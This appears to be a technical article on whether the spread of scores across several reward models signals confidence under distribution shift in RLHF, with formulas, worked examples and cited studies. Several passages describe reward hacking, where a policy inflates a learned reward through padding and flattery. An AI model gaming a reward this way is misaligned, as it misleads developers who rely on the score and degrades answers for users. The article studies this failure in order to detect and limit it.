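# Predictive variance of reward models as a signal of confidence under distribution shift

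## Reward models, their scores and the meaning of variance

A reward model is a language model adapted to score the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers use it in place of a human judge to train another language model or filter its responses, since people cannot rate them all. The predictive variance of a reward model is the spread of the scores that several plausible reward models give the same response. Researchers compute it in the hope that scores with a smaller spread are more reliable. Such a signal matters most under distribution shift, when the responses to be scored differ from those in the reward model's training data.

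Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model by checking its answers automatically, but they still use learned reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

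### Learning a score from preferences

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a rater has marked the better one. The rater may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the user preferred that answer. The label records which response the user preferred and does not rate either one.

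The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

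To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small "head" that produces one number. The language model converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a vector of features with 4,096 entries in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The head multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. Training then adjusts the weights to make this loss small, on average, over all the pairs:

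loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

If the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31. It rises to 0.69 for a tie and to 1.31 if the loser scores 1 point higher, so pairs in the wrong order affect the weights most. Liu and colleagues point out that when the embedding stays fixed and training changes only the head, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. In practice, developers usually train the language model as well, and Lambert reports that most make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

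Both formulas use only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability and no loss, so a score of 4 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses. This causes trouble when comparing the scores of several reward models.

### How using the score shifts the distribution

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to improve its output with a reward model is best-of-n: draw n responses, score them all and keep the highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely, and the usual objective is to maximise

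average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. The KL penalty subtracts β times this divergence from the reward.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this known solution. Because of the exponential, small errors in the reward can have large effects. If β is 0.05 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.1, that error alone multiplies the response's odds against a correctly scored rival by e², or about 7.4, at the optimum. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move towards it, favouring overrated responses as readily as good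 ones. Best-of-n has a milder form of the same problem, because the highest of n imperfect scores is more likely than an average one to be too high.

In the standard pipeline, the preference pairs come from the starting policy, but the reward model scores responses from a policy that changes with every update. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more pairs from the starting policy do not solve this problem. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training picks the version that best fits the starting policy's responses. In general, a different version would best fit the later policy's responses, and training would not find it even with unlimited pairs from the starting policy.

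The paper illustrates the argument with a toy problem in which each response is a point in a square. The true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, the starting policy is a cloud of points around the centre, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units. At first the network ranks pairs of points from the policy correctly. As the policy moves away from the centre, the rankings get worse, and the true reward rises for a while and then declines.

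Ackermann and colleagues also tested a remedy on language models. They periodically retrained the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a small model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. But the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first one, and in a separate single-run comparison that change alone produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. The mathematics and the toy problem are therefore stronger evidence than this result that distribution shift causes bad scores.

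Researchers call the resulting failure over-optimisation, or reward hacking, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Typical symptoms are padding and flattery, which raise the score without improving the answer. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. But it penalises a move towards a much better response as heavily as an equally large move towards an overrated one. A measure of confidence for each score would let developers be more selective about which moves to penalise.

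### What a bare score lacks

A reward model might give a score of 2.0 to both a routine summary and a page of strange, repetitive text, and the score alone would not distinguish the two cases. The preference probability is also ambiguous, since 50% may mean that two responses are equally good or that the training data gave the model no basis for ranking them. The labels also discard information about strength of preference. Hahami and colleagues observe that standard training treats a preference held with 51% confidence exactly like one held with 99%.

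A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is an average over a fixed set of response pairs, whereas reinforcement learning applies the model only to what the current policy writes. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the measured accuracy may mislead when the policy's responses differ greatly from the benchmark's.

What the single score hides is that a finite set of preference pairs never determines one reward model. Many settings of the weights fit the same pairs about equally well. They agree, more or less, on the pairs themselves, and they may disagree about everything else. Predictive variance measures that disagreement. With K reward models that give the same prompt and response the scores r₁ to r_K, it is

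variance = [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_K − m)²] / (K − 1), where m is the mean of the K scores

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose five reward models score a routine summary at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. If the same models score a strange text at 0.4, 1.0, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.5, the mean is still 2.0, but the standard deviation is about 1.3. Such a group of models, called an ensemble, is the most common way to obtain the variance. Bayesian methods instead use a probability distribution over the model's weights.

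Variance can be misleading as a measure of confidence because preference data fix only the differences between scores. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores every response 10 points higher, which produces a large variance without any real disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, therefore adds a term to the training loss that pulls each model's scores towards zero, and describes this as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the scores quadruples it, so a threshold that suits one set of reward models may not suit another.

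The estimate is also rough when K is small. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error of the variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues calculate to be 71% for five models. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would require about 200 models. A modest difference in variance between two responses, computed from five scores each, is therefore weak evidence.

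Predictive variance is different from reward variance, which Razin and colleagues define as the spread of one reward model's scores over the different responses that a policy gives to one prompt. Reward variance describes how well the reward model separates those responses. When it is low, the policy has little to learn from and training becomes very slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Predictive variance is the spread of different reward models' scores for the same response, and a low value is supposed to be a good sign. An ensemble could have high reward variance and low predictive variance if its members spread a policy's responses widely but agree on each score.

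### Missing data and divided raters

Statisticians divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or disagreement in the thing being measured. More data of the right kind reduces only the epistemic part.

Uncertainty is epistemic when, for example, a reward model trained on short English summaries has to score a legal contract. Raters might agree perfectly about which of two contracts is better, but the training data contain nothing that would settle it. Training on a few thousand pairs of contracts would help.

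Lambert gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty using two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Both are competent, and neither is the correct answer. Raters could easily split over them, and collecting more ratings would only measure the split more precisely. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that preferences vary from person to person and, within one person, with mood and context.

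A standard identity makes the division exact. Let Y be 1 if the rater prefers response A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of Y = 1 according to one of the plausible reward models. Applied to preferences, the decomposition that *RewardUQ* uses becomes

total variance of Y = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p) across models

The term on the left of the plus sign is epistemic, and the term on the right is aleatoric. Suppose every reward model gives p = 0.5 for the poems. The epistemic part is then 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the contracts, suppose half the models give p = 0.9 and the other half give p = 0.1. The epistemic part is then 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. The average prediction (0.5) and the total variance (0.25) are the same in both cases, so only the split between the terms shows that more data would help with the contracts but not with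 the poems.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response one fixed reward and places all of the rater noise in the label, treating the rater's choice as a weighted coin toss. Under this assumption, uncertainty about the reward itself is purely epistemic, as *RewardUQ* explains. Other researchers assume that the reward varies too. Lou and colleagues train a reward model to output a mean and a variance for each response, intending the variance to represent the spread of human preferences. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) draws the same distinction, classifying the variance of a predicted reward distribution as aleatoric and a distribution over the reward model's weights as epistemic. Two papers can therefore both report "the variance of the reward" even though more data would shrink it in one and not in the other. Here, predictive variance always means the spread across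 reward models.

### What "confidence" might mean

Someone who wants to know how confident a reward model is may be asking any of these questions:

- Is this input unfamiliar, that is, unlike the training data?
- Is this score wrong?
- Would raters disagree about this response?

For a single response, the familiarity of the input, the accuracy of the score and the agreement among raters can vary separately. If the training data contain no verse, correct cooking instructions written in verse are unfamiliar, but their score may still be right because the features that make instructions good carry over. If raters in the training data tended to choose longer answers, every reward model trained on those data rewards length, so a padded answer to an ordinary question scores too high even though it is familiar. The goldfish poems are also familiar, and it is correct to score them nearly equally,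 but the raters still disagree about them.

Predictive variance measures how tightly the training data constrain the score, given the kind of reward model in use. It detects unfamiliar inputs to the extent that the models being compared are free to disagree where they have no data, and wrong scores to the extent that the errors come from that same freedom. If all the models learned to reward padding, for example, they can agree closely on an inflated score for a padded answer. The variance also may not reflect disagreement among raters.

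Lou and colleagues take the optimistic view that scores with low uncertainty are far more reliable. They give the example of an incorrect response on which the members of an ensemble diverge widely, which they take as a sign that the models lack the relevant knowledge. A testable version of this view is that variance is low near the training data, high far from it, and high wherever the score is wrong. Variance could rise with distance from the training data and still be low for some wrong scores, which would be a problem for anyone who trains a policy on the score, because they mainly need variance to identify errors.

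## How variance should behave near and far from the training data

Two simple models have exact or nearly exact formulas for the variance, so we can check whether it is low near the training data, high far from it, and high wherever the score is wrong. In a Gaussian process, variance is low near the training data and high far from it. In a Bayesian linear reward head, which is closer to the reward models that developers use, this is true only in some directions. Neither model guarantees high variance wherever the score is wrong.

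### A Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, here over possible reward functions. Before it has any data, it gives the reward at every input a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its kernel, k(x, x′), is the correlation between the rewards at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, which with unit length is

k(x, x′) = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between x and x′

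Neighbouring inputs therefore have nearly equal rewards, while the rewards of inputs three units apart have a correlation of only 0.01. After n noisy observations of the reward, the variance at a new input x is

variance(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c

The vector c contains the kernel values between x and each of the n training inputs, and the matrix K contains the kernel values between the training inputs. Each observation has noise variance s², and I is the identity matrix. The formula starts from the prior variance, k(x, x), and reduces it based on the data. The reduction is large when x correlates strongly with the training inputs.

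For a single observation with noise variance 0.1, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−d²)/1.1. The variance is 0.09 at the observed input, 0.67 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2, and almost exactly 1, the prior value, from a distance of 3 onward. It can therefore be used to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but not to rank the unfamiliar ones, since an input at distance 30 gets almost the same value as one at distance 3. The distance at which the variance levels off depends on the kernel's length scale, and with a length scale of 3 instead of 1, the variance at distance 3 would be only 0.67.

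More data at one input barely reduces the variance elsewhere. A hundred observations of the same input reduce the variance there from 0.09 to 0.001, but they reduce the variance at a distance of 1 only from 0.67 to 0.63 and hardly change it at a distance of 3. Researchers call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. The distance between two raw images or texts means little, so van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, first convert each input to features with a neural network and apply the Gaussian process to the features. In a reward model, the embedding would serve as these features.

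The variance formula does not include the observed rewards. With a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, so it would be the same even if the model's predictions fit the observations badly.

### A Bayesian linear reward head

The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* learns from comparisons instead of observed rewards. It is the usual linear head with a distribution over its weights in place of a single setting. The reward of a response with embedding z is θᵀz, where θ is the vector of weights. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, another normal distribution, centred on the best-fitting weights, describes the settings that remain plausible. (This step is known as the Laplace approximation.) The variance of the reward is then

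variance(z) = zᵀH⁻¹z, where H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training pairs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. H is large in directions where the two embeddings in a pair differ often or widely. Because the formula uses the inverse of H, the variance is small in those directions.

The factor w is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the preferred response wins. It is 0.25 for a predicted tie and 0.045 when the predicted rewards differ by 3. Near-ties therefore count for more, because the outcome of a lopsided comparison is almost certain in advance, so it rules out few settings of the weights.

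As an example, suppose the model has two features, one measuring how detailed an answer is and the other how much it resembles verse, and let λ be 1. Each of the n training pairs compares two prose answers, one with detail 0 and one with detail 1. In the fitted model, each unit of detail adds 1 to the reward. The more detailed answer then has a predicted 73% chance of winning, so w is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.197, whichever answer the rater chose. H is diagonal, with entries 0.197n + 1 for detail and 1 for verse.

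With 100 pairs, the entry for detail is 20.7. An answer at z = (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 1/√20.7, or 0.22. The other values follow in the same way:

| Answer | Standard deviation, n = 100 | Standard deviation, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detail, prose (1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Extreme detail, prose (5, 0) | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| No detail, strong verse (0, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last two answers are equally far from the origin, but their standard deviations differ by a factor of 4.5 with 100 pairs and 44 with 10,000. The standard deviation depends on an answer's direction from the origin as well as its distance. Answers within the pairs differ in detail, which constrains the weight on detail, but they never differ in verse, so the weight on verse keeps its prior distribution however many pairs there are. If verse has no effect on the reward, a hundred comparisons between answers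 that differ by 1 on verse would reduce the verse answer's standard deviation from 5 to about 1.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) describes the same situation in a logistic regression with two inputs, one of which barely changes in the training data. That input's effect is hard to tell apart from a constant, so both a large and a small coefficient remain plausible. The choice between them affects predictions only when the input takes a different value in a new case.

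Unlike the Gaussian process's variance, the linear head's variance never levels off. Doubling z doubles the standard deviation, so the formula can rank distant answers along any one direction. Rankings across directions are less reliable, because the variance depends on λ in directions without data and on the number of pairs in the others.

The experiments in *RewardUQ* leave out the factor w, so updating H as new pairs arrive takes less computation. In the example, leaving out w would raise the entry for detail from 20.7 to 101 and lower the first standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.10. The apparent confidence would more than double even though the data, embedding and fitted weights were unchanged. The standard deviation is therefore easier to use for ranking responses than as a literal margin of error.

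### Small variance and a large error

Now suppose detail helps only up to a point. The true reward rises with slope 1 until detail reaches 1, then falls at the same rate as the extra detail becomes padding. All the training pairs lie on the rising part, so a straight line fits them perfectly. For an answer with detail 5, the linear head predicts a reward of 5. The true reward is 1 − 4 = −3, so the error is 8.

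With 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation at this answer is 0.11, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction would run from 4.8 to 5.2. The error was about 7 standard deviations with 100 pairs, is about 71 with 10,000, and would be about 700 with a million. More data of the same kind shrink the variance far from the data but don't change the error, because comparisons between detail 0 and detail 1, however many, can't show what happens beyond 1.

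The formula treats those comparisons as evidence about detail 5 because the model assumes the same slope everywhere. If that assumption were true, 0.11 would be correct. The variance is calculated as if the model's form were right, so it doesn't account for the chance that the form is wrong.

A Gaussian process with the kernel above would do better here. At detail 5, four units beyond the data, its prediction would be close to the prior mean of 0 and its standard deviation close to 1. The error would be 3 standard deviations instead of 71. But this improvement also depends on an assumption about form, that rewards four units apart are nearly unrelated. A kernel with a length scale of 20 would extrapolate with much more confidence.

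An experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues shows the same contrast. They compared two approximations to a Gaussian process on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the middle of the training data. The first, used in a method called SNGP, replaces the process with a linear model on a finite number of features. Its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million points from the same distribution it was as narrow as on the data, even though the gap was still empty. The second approximation does not reduce the process to a fixed set of features, and its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both training set sizes.

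A linear reward head on a fixed embedding is also a linear model on a finite number of features, so it has the same weakness. In an embedding with thousands of features, few directions would have as little data as verse does in the example. If the answers in each pair also differed by 0.1 on verse, with the more detailed answer scoring higher on verse half of the time, 10,000 pairs would reduce the standard deviation at (0, 5) from 5 to 1.1. Tiny incidental differences between ordinary answers would then produce fairly confident scores for strong verse.

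Slavutsky and Blei trace the problem to the standard Bayesian set-up, in which the distribution over weights is fixed once training ends. The model uses a new input to calculate that input's reward, but the range of plausible weights does not widen, however unfamiliar the input is. Slavutsky and Blei propose a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that the range can widen when a shift makes the learned relationship doubtful.

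They also argue against using distance from the training data alone. In a logistic regression with one input, training data near the decision boundary can be enough for good predictions over the whole range, including inputs far from any example. A measure of distance would flag many harmless inputs in this case. If the training data lie at the two extremes instead, the boundary is poorly located and predictions in between suffer. A shift matters when it affects the part of the relationship that the data left undetermined, and a fixed measure of distance can't show whether it does.

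Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* that the problem of form remains when a neural network replaces the straight line, even if the network is flexible enough to represent the true function. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. Regularisation, which limits how closely networks fit the data, made the members smooth over the oscillations. Their predictions on the left were clearly wrong but similar to one another, so the epistemic variance was low. The misfit was instead counted as noise in the data, which made the aleatoric estimate there too high.

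Statisticians divide expected error into noise, bias and variance, where bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. The spread between models can measure only variance. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking for bias separately on held-out data. In the example about detail, the held-out pairs would have to include very detailed answers to reveal the bias, and a developer would first have to suspect that detail mattered.

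### Why neural networks depart further from the ideal

Both formulas measure distance in the embedding. If the language model gives an unfamiliar response nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, the two get the same variance, and the head cannot recover the difference. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. In their illustration, a network learning to separate two clusters of points in a plane squeezes the plane onto a line, so a point that began far from both clusters lands on top of one.

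The effect can be severe. One study trained networks with Gaussian-process outputs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on photographs of house numbers. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. One method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a constrained one. Accuracy on the familiar images was 93.6% without the constraint and 95.7% with it, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the failure. The two networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. A second method's AUROC dropped less without the constraint, from 0.958 to 0.876.

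The constraint requires distances between features to stay within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs. The lower limit prevents distinct inputs from collapsing to the same features, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) constrains its network for the same reason.

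Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the training objective for these Gaussian processes favours collapse, because it includes a term that falls as the features line up. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such term, but it also has no term that preserves differences irrelevant to the training preferences. If the raters never saw verse, the loss does not train the network to keep verse and prose apart. Pretraining probably keeps many such differences in the embedding, but this depends on the language model, and the head cannot enforce it.

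Methods for reward models often assume that variance is higher far from the training data. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) computes uncertainty from the last-layer embeddings because a response unlike the preference data should have higher uncertainty. This holds only when the response's embedding is also unlike those of the data, so a response that a reader would find very strange may still have low uncertainty.

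An ensemble of separately trained networks need not use a distance formula, but its variance is high far from the training data only if its members extrapolate differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often extrapolate in the same way. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, this means predicting each category in proportion to its frequency in training. The pattern held for images and text, three kinds of loss and repeated training runs.

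Kang and colleagues did not test reward models trained on preferences, but their result suggests that such models might drift towards the best constant score on unfamiliar text. If a reward model gives every response the same score, any constant fits the Bradley–Terry loss equally well. Adding the term that pulls scores towards zero makes zero the best constant. If all the members of an ensemble drifted towards zero on unfamiliar text, their variance would fall with distance from the training data.

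The proposed mechanism would also affect the linear formula, zᵀH⁻¹z. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features, so the network's constant terms determined the output. Halving the length of z halves the standard deviation. However, the features of unfamiliar inputs also pointed more often in directions that the network's weights did not cover, which could raise the variance if the training pairs did not vary in those directions either. The net effect could be to raise or lower the variance.

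Agreement on a score near zero would do little harm by itself, since a policy gains nothing from an average score. The danger is strange responses with high scores. Kang and colleagues report that adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead a network, did not follow the pattern. Training a policy on a reward model is a search for high scores, and in that respect it is more like an adversarial attack than like blurring a photograph. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed in *Helping or Herding?* that trained reward models do sometimes agree on a high score for a bad response.

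There is also some evidence that reward models can disagree more on responses closer to their training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies, each under more pressure than the last to stay close to its starting point, and scored their answers to mathematics problems with an ensemble of three reward models. As the pressure increased, the answers moved closer to the centre of the reward models' training data in the embedding, but the average standard deviation of their scores rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. With only three policies, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six. Distance from the centre is also a crude measure, since a response can be near the average of the training data but far from every example in it. The result is too weak to establish a rule, but it is a reason to measure distance and disagreement separately.

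### Rewards, margins and probabilities

The apparent size of the variance depends on which quantity it is measured for. The score of a single response is the least informative, because its absolute level depends on an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can even differ from one prompt to the next.

The same thing happens with the linear head. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses in a pair, so the difference is zero and training never reduces the variance in that direction. Suppose the second feature in the earlier example measured the topic of the prompt instead of verse. With 100 pairs, the rewards for two answers at (1, 5) and (0, 5) would each have a standard deviation of about 5. The margin (the difference between the two rewards) is what matters when choosing between the answers, and its standard deviation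 would be only 0.22.

Such offsets account for only part of the disagreement between reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten linear heads to one partly trained language model, froze the language model and trained the heads in parallel. The reward for the preferred response varied substantially across the heads, and so did the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, which a constant offset would not change.

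Converting margins to probabilities can also reverse which pair of responses looks more uncertain. Suppose three reward models give margins of 6, 8 and 10 between responses A and B, with a standard deviation of 2. The sigmoid turns these margins into probabilities of 0.998, 0.9997 and 0.99995, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. For another pair, the models give margins of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probabilities are then 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The first pair's standard deviation is four times the second's on the reward scale, but only about a hundredth of it on the probability scale.

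Whether to measure variance in probabilities or rewards depends on the use. All three models prefer A in the first pair, but they disagree about which response is better in the second. Probabilities are the right scale for judging whether the ranking is reliable or choosing which pair to send to a human rater. The epistemic term in the decomposition of preference uncertainty is on this scale. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards themselves, so the first pair matters more there. With β = 1, a margin of 10 instead of 6 multiplies the odds of A against B under the optimal policy by e⁴, or about 55. This difference would go unnoticed if a filter on probabilities passed the first pair as settled.

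### Classifiers under dataset shift

Most early evidence on uncertainty under distribution shift comes from classifiers and is measured on the probability scale. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and advertising-click records, then tested them on data altered by increasing amounts. For the larger image tests, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. They also used inputs that belonged to none of the known categories.

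Their main measure was calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, so 0 is perfect. The results for CIFAR-10 cover all 80 corrupted versions of the test images:

| Method | Median calibration error | Error at the 75th percentile |
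|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout throughout the network | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a constant chosen on familiar data, which corrects its overall confidence. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and compares the resulting predictions. On mildly corrupted images, several methods did about equally well. All of them got worse as the corruption increased, but the ensemble did so most slowly. Doubling the filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. Five members were enough for most of the gain.

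Last-layer dropout did no better than a single network on shifted images, and this is the result most relevant to reward heads. One would expect it if the features had already lost the information that distinguishes new inputs from the training data. In the same study, a Gaussian process on the last layer did no better than the other last-layer methods.

Ensembles were not reliable in absolute terms either. On a bacterial DNA task, where many test sequences came from bacteria absent from the training data, the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. On the advertising data, the ensemble's calibration error was about average among the methods. The study measured the confidence of the final prediction, which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so it is only indirect evidence about the variance between reward models.

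*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found that calibration still worsened under shift in general, but much less for large models with newer architectures. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some recent image models are underconfident on familiar images and become better calibrated as the shift increases. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, the calibration error of the recent models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Confidence still rose relative to accuracy in the recent models, but this offset their initial underconfidence, so the improvement does not mean that they detect the shift. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, and it increased one model's calibration error by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images.

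Other findings from 2019 have held up. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Ensembles of only three models still improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a large pretrained model, and combining the two worked best. The paper also tests a correction that lowers confidence according to distance from the training data in the embedding. This helped considerably on one mammography dataset, made little difference on several others and did harm in some cases.

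The closest analogy to a reward head on a frozen language model is a small classifier trained on the features of a large, frozen, pretrained image model, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested on satellite images. Temperature scaling did not help under simulated cloud, where the average calibration error of the models pretrained on satellite data went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped in part. A Gaussian process on the frozen features was the least overconfident method under shift and had similar accuracy, but its calibration was worse on clear images.

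## Ways to compute the variance, and what each one leaves out

Each method varies some parts of the reward model and holds the rest fixed. The variance reflects only the parts that vary, so no method compares every reward model that would fit the preference data. The compute required ranges from several complete pretraining runs to one extra matrix multiplication per score.

### Ensembles of complete models

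The most compute-intensive approach is to train K complete reward models on the same preference pairs. The mean m of their scores r₁ to r_K serves as the reward, and the standard deviation s = √( [(r₁ − m)² + … + (r_K − m)²] / (K − 1) ) serves as its uncertainty. Training and scoring each take K times as much compute as they would with one reward model.

The members of an ensemble differ because they use different random seeds. In a finetune ensemble, the members start from the same pretrained language model, and the seed affects only the final training on preferences, for example through the initial weights of the head and the order of the pairs. In a pretrain ensemble, the seeds differ from the start of pretraining, so the language models also have different initial weights and are pretrained on different samples of text.

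Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and finetuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they grouped into ensembles of five that either shared a pretraining run or came from different ones. On held-out pairs similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries at the largest size, their mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models disagreed much more on unfamiliar responses, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

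This is probably because finetuning mostly adapts features learned in pretraining. If a pretrained model barely distinguishes a sound argument from a fluent imitation of one, all five reward models built on it start with the same weakness. The variance of a finetune ensemble therefore gives little evidence about whether the pretrained features are adequate.

The members of a pretrain ensemble still share the same preference pairs, architecture and Bradley–Terry assumption. Some developers also vary the data by bootstrapping, which means training each member on pairs drawn at random, with replacement, from the full set. With a large dataset, each member misses about 37% of the pairs. The variance then includes some of the uncertainty about which pairs happened to be collected, but bootstrapping cannot add kinds of response that the dataset lacks.

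### The error in the variance itself

The 71% relative error of a variance estimated from five scores has a short derivation. Suppose that the scores from all the reward models that training could produce are normally distributed with variance v. Then (K − 1)s²/v has a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is K − 1 and whose variance is 2(K − 1). Dividing by K − 1 shows that s²/v has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of

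√(2(K − 1)) / (K − 1) = √(2/(K − 1))

For K = 5, this is √0.5, or about 0.71. It is 100% for three members, 53% for eight and 32% for twenty.

Underestimates are the main danger, because anyone who searches many responses for a high score with a low variance will tend to find them. Under the same distribution, a five-member ensemble has a 9% chance of estimating the variance at less than a quarter of its true value. A response whose true standard deviation is 2 would then appear to have a standard deviation below 1. With 20 members, the chance is less than 0.1%.

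Adding members brings s² closer to v, but it does not measure the bias in the scores.

### Offsets between members

The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can also inflate an ensemble's variance. Each member can end up with a different constant C(x) for a prompt x, and training does not correct this because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to x leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

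Suppose two models score three responses to one prompt. Model B's scores are about 6 points higher than model A's:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Standard deviation | A, centred | B, centred | Standard deviation, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 4.9 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Centring subtracts each model's average score, which is 1 for A and 7 for B. After centring, the models agree exactly on response 1 and disagree equally on the other two, whereas response 2 looked the most certain before. The offset between the averages inflates every standard deviation and also changes their order, so that responses look more certain when the higher-scoring model gives them lower scores.

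Averaging the two models' scores is safe, since the offsets raise the average by the same amount for all three responses. But taking the lower score would give model B no influence, because model A's score is always lower.

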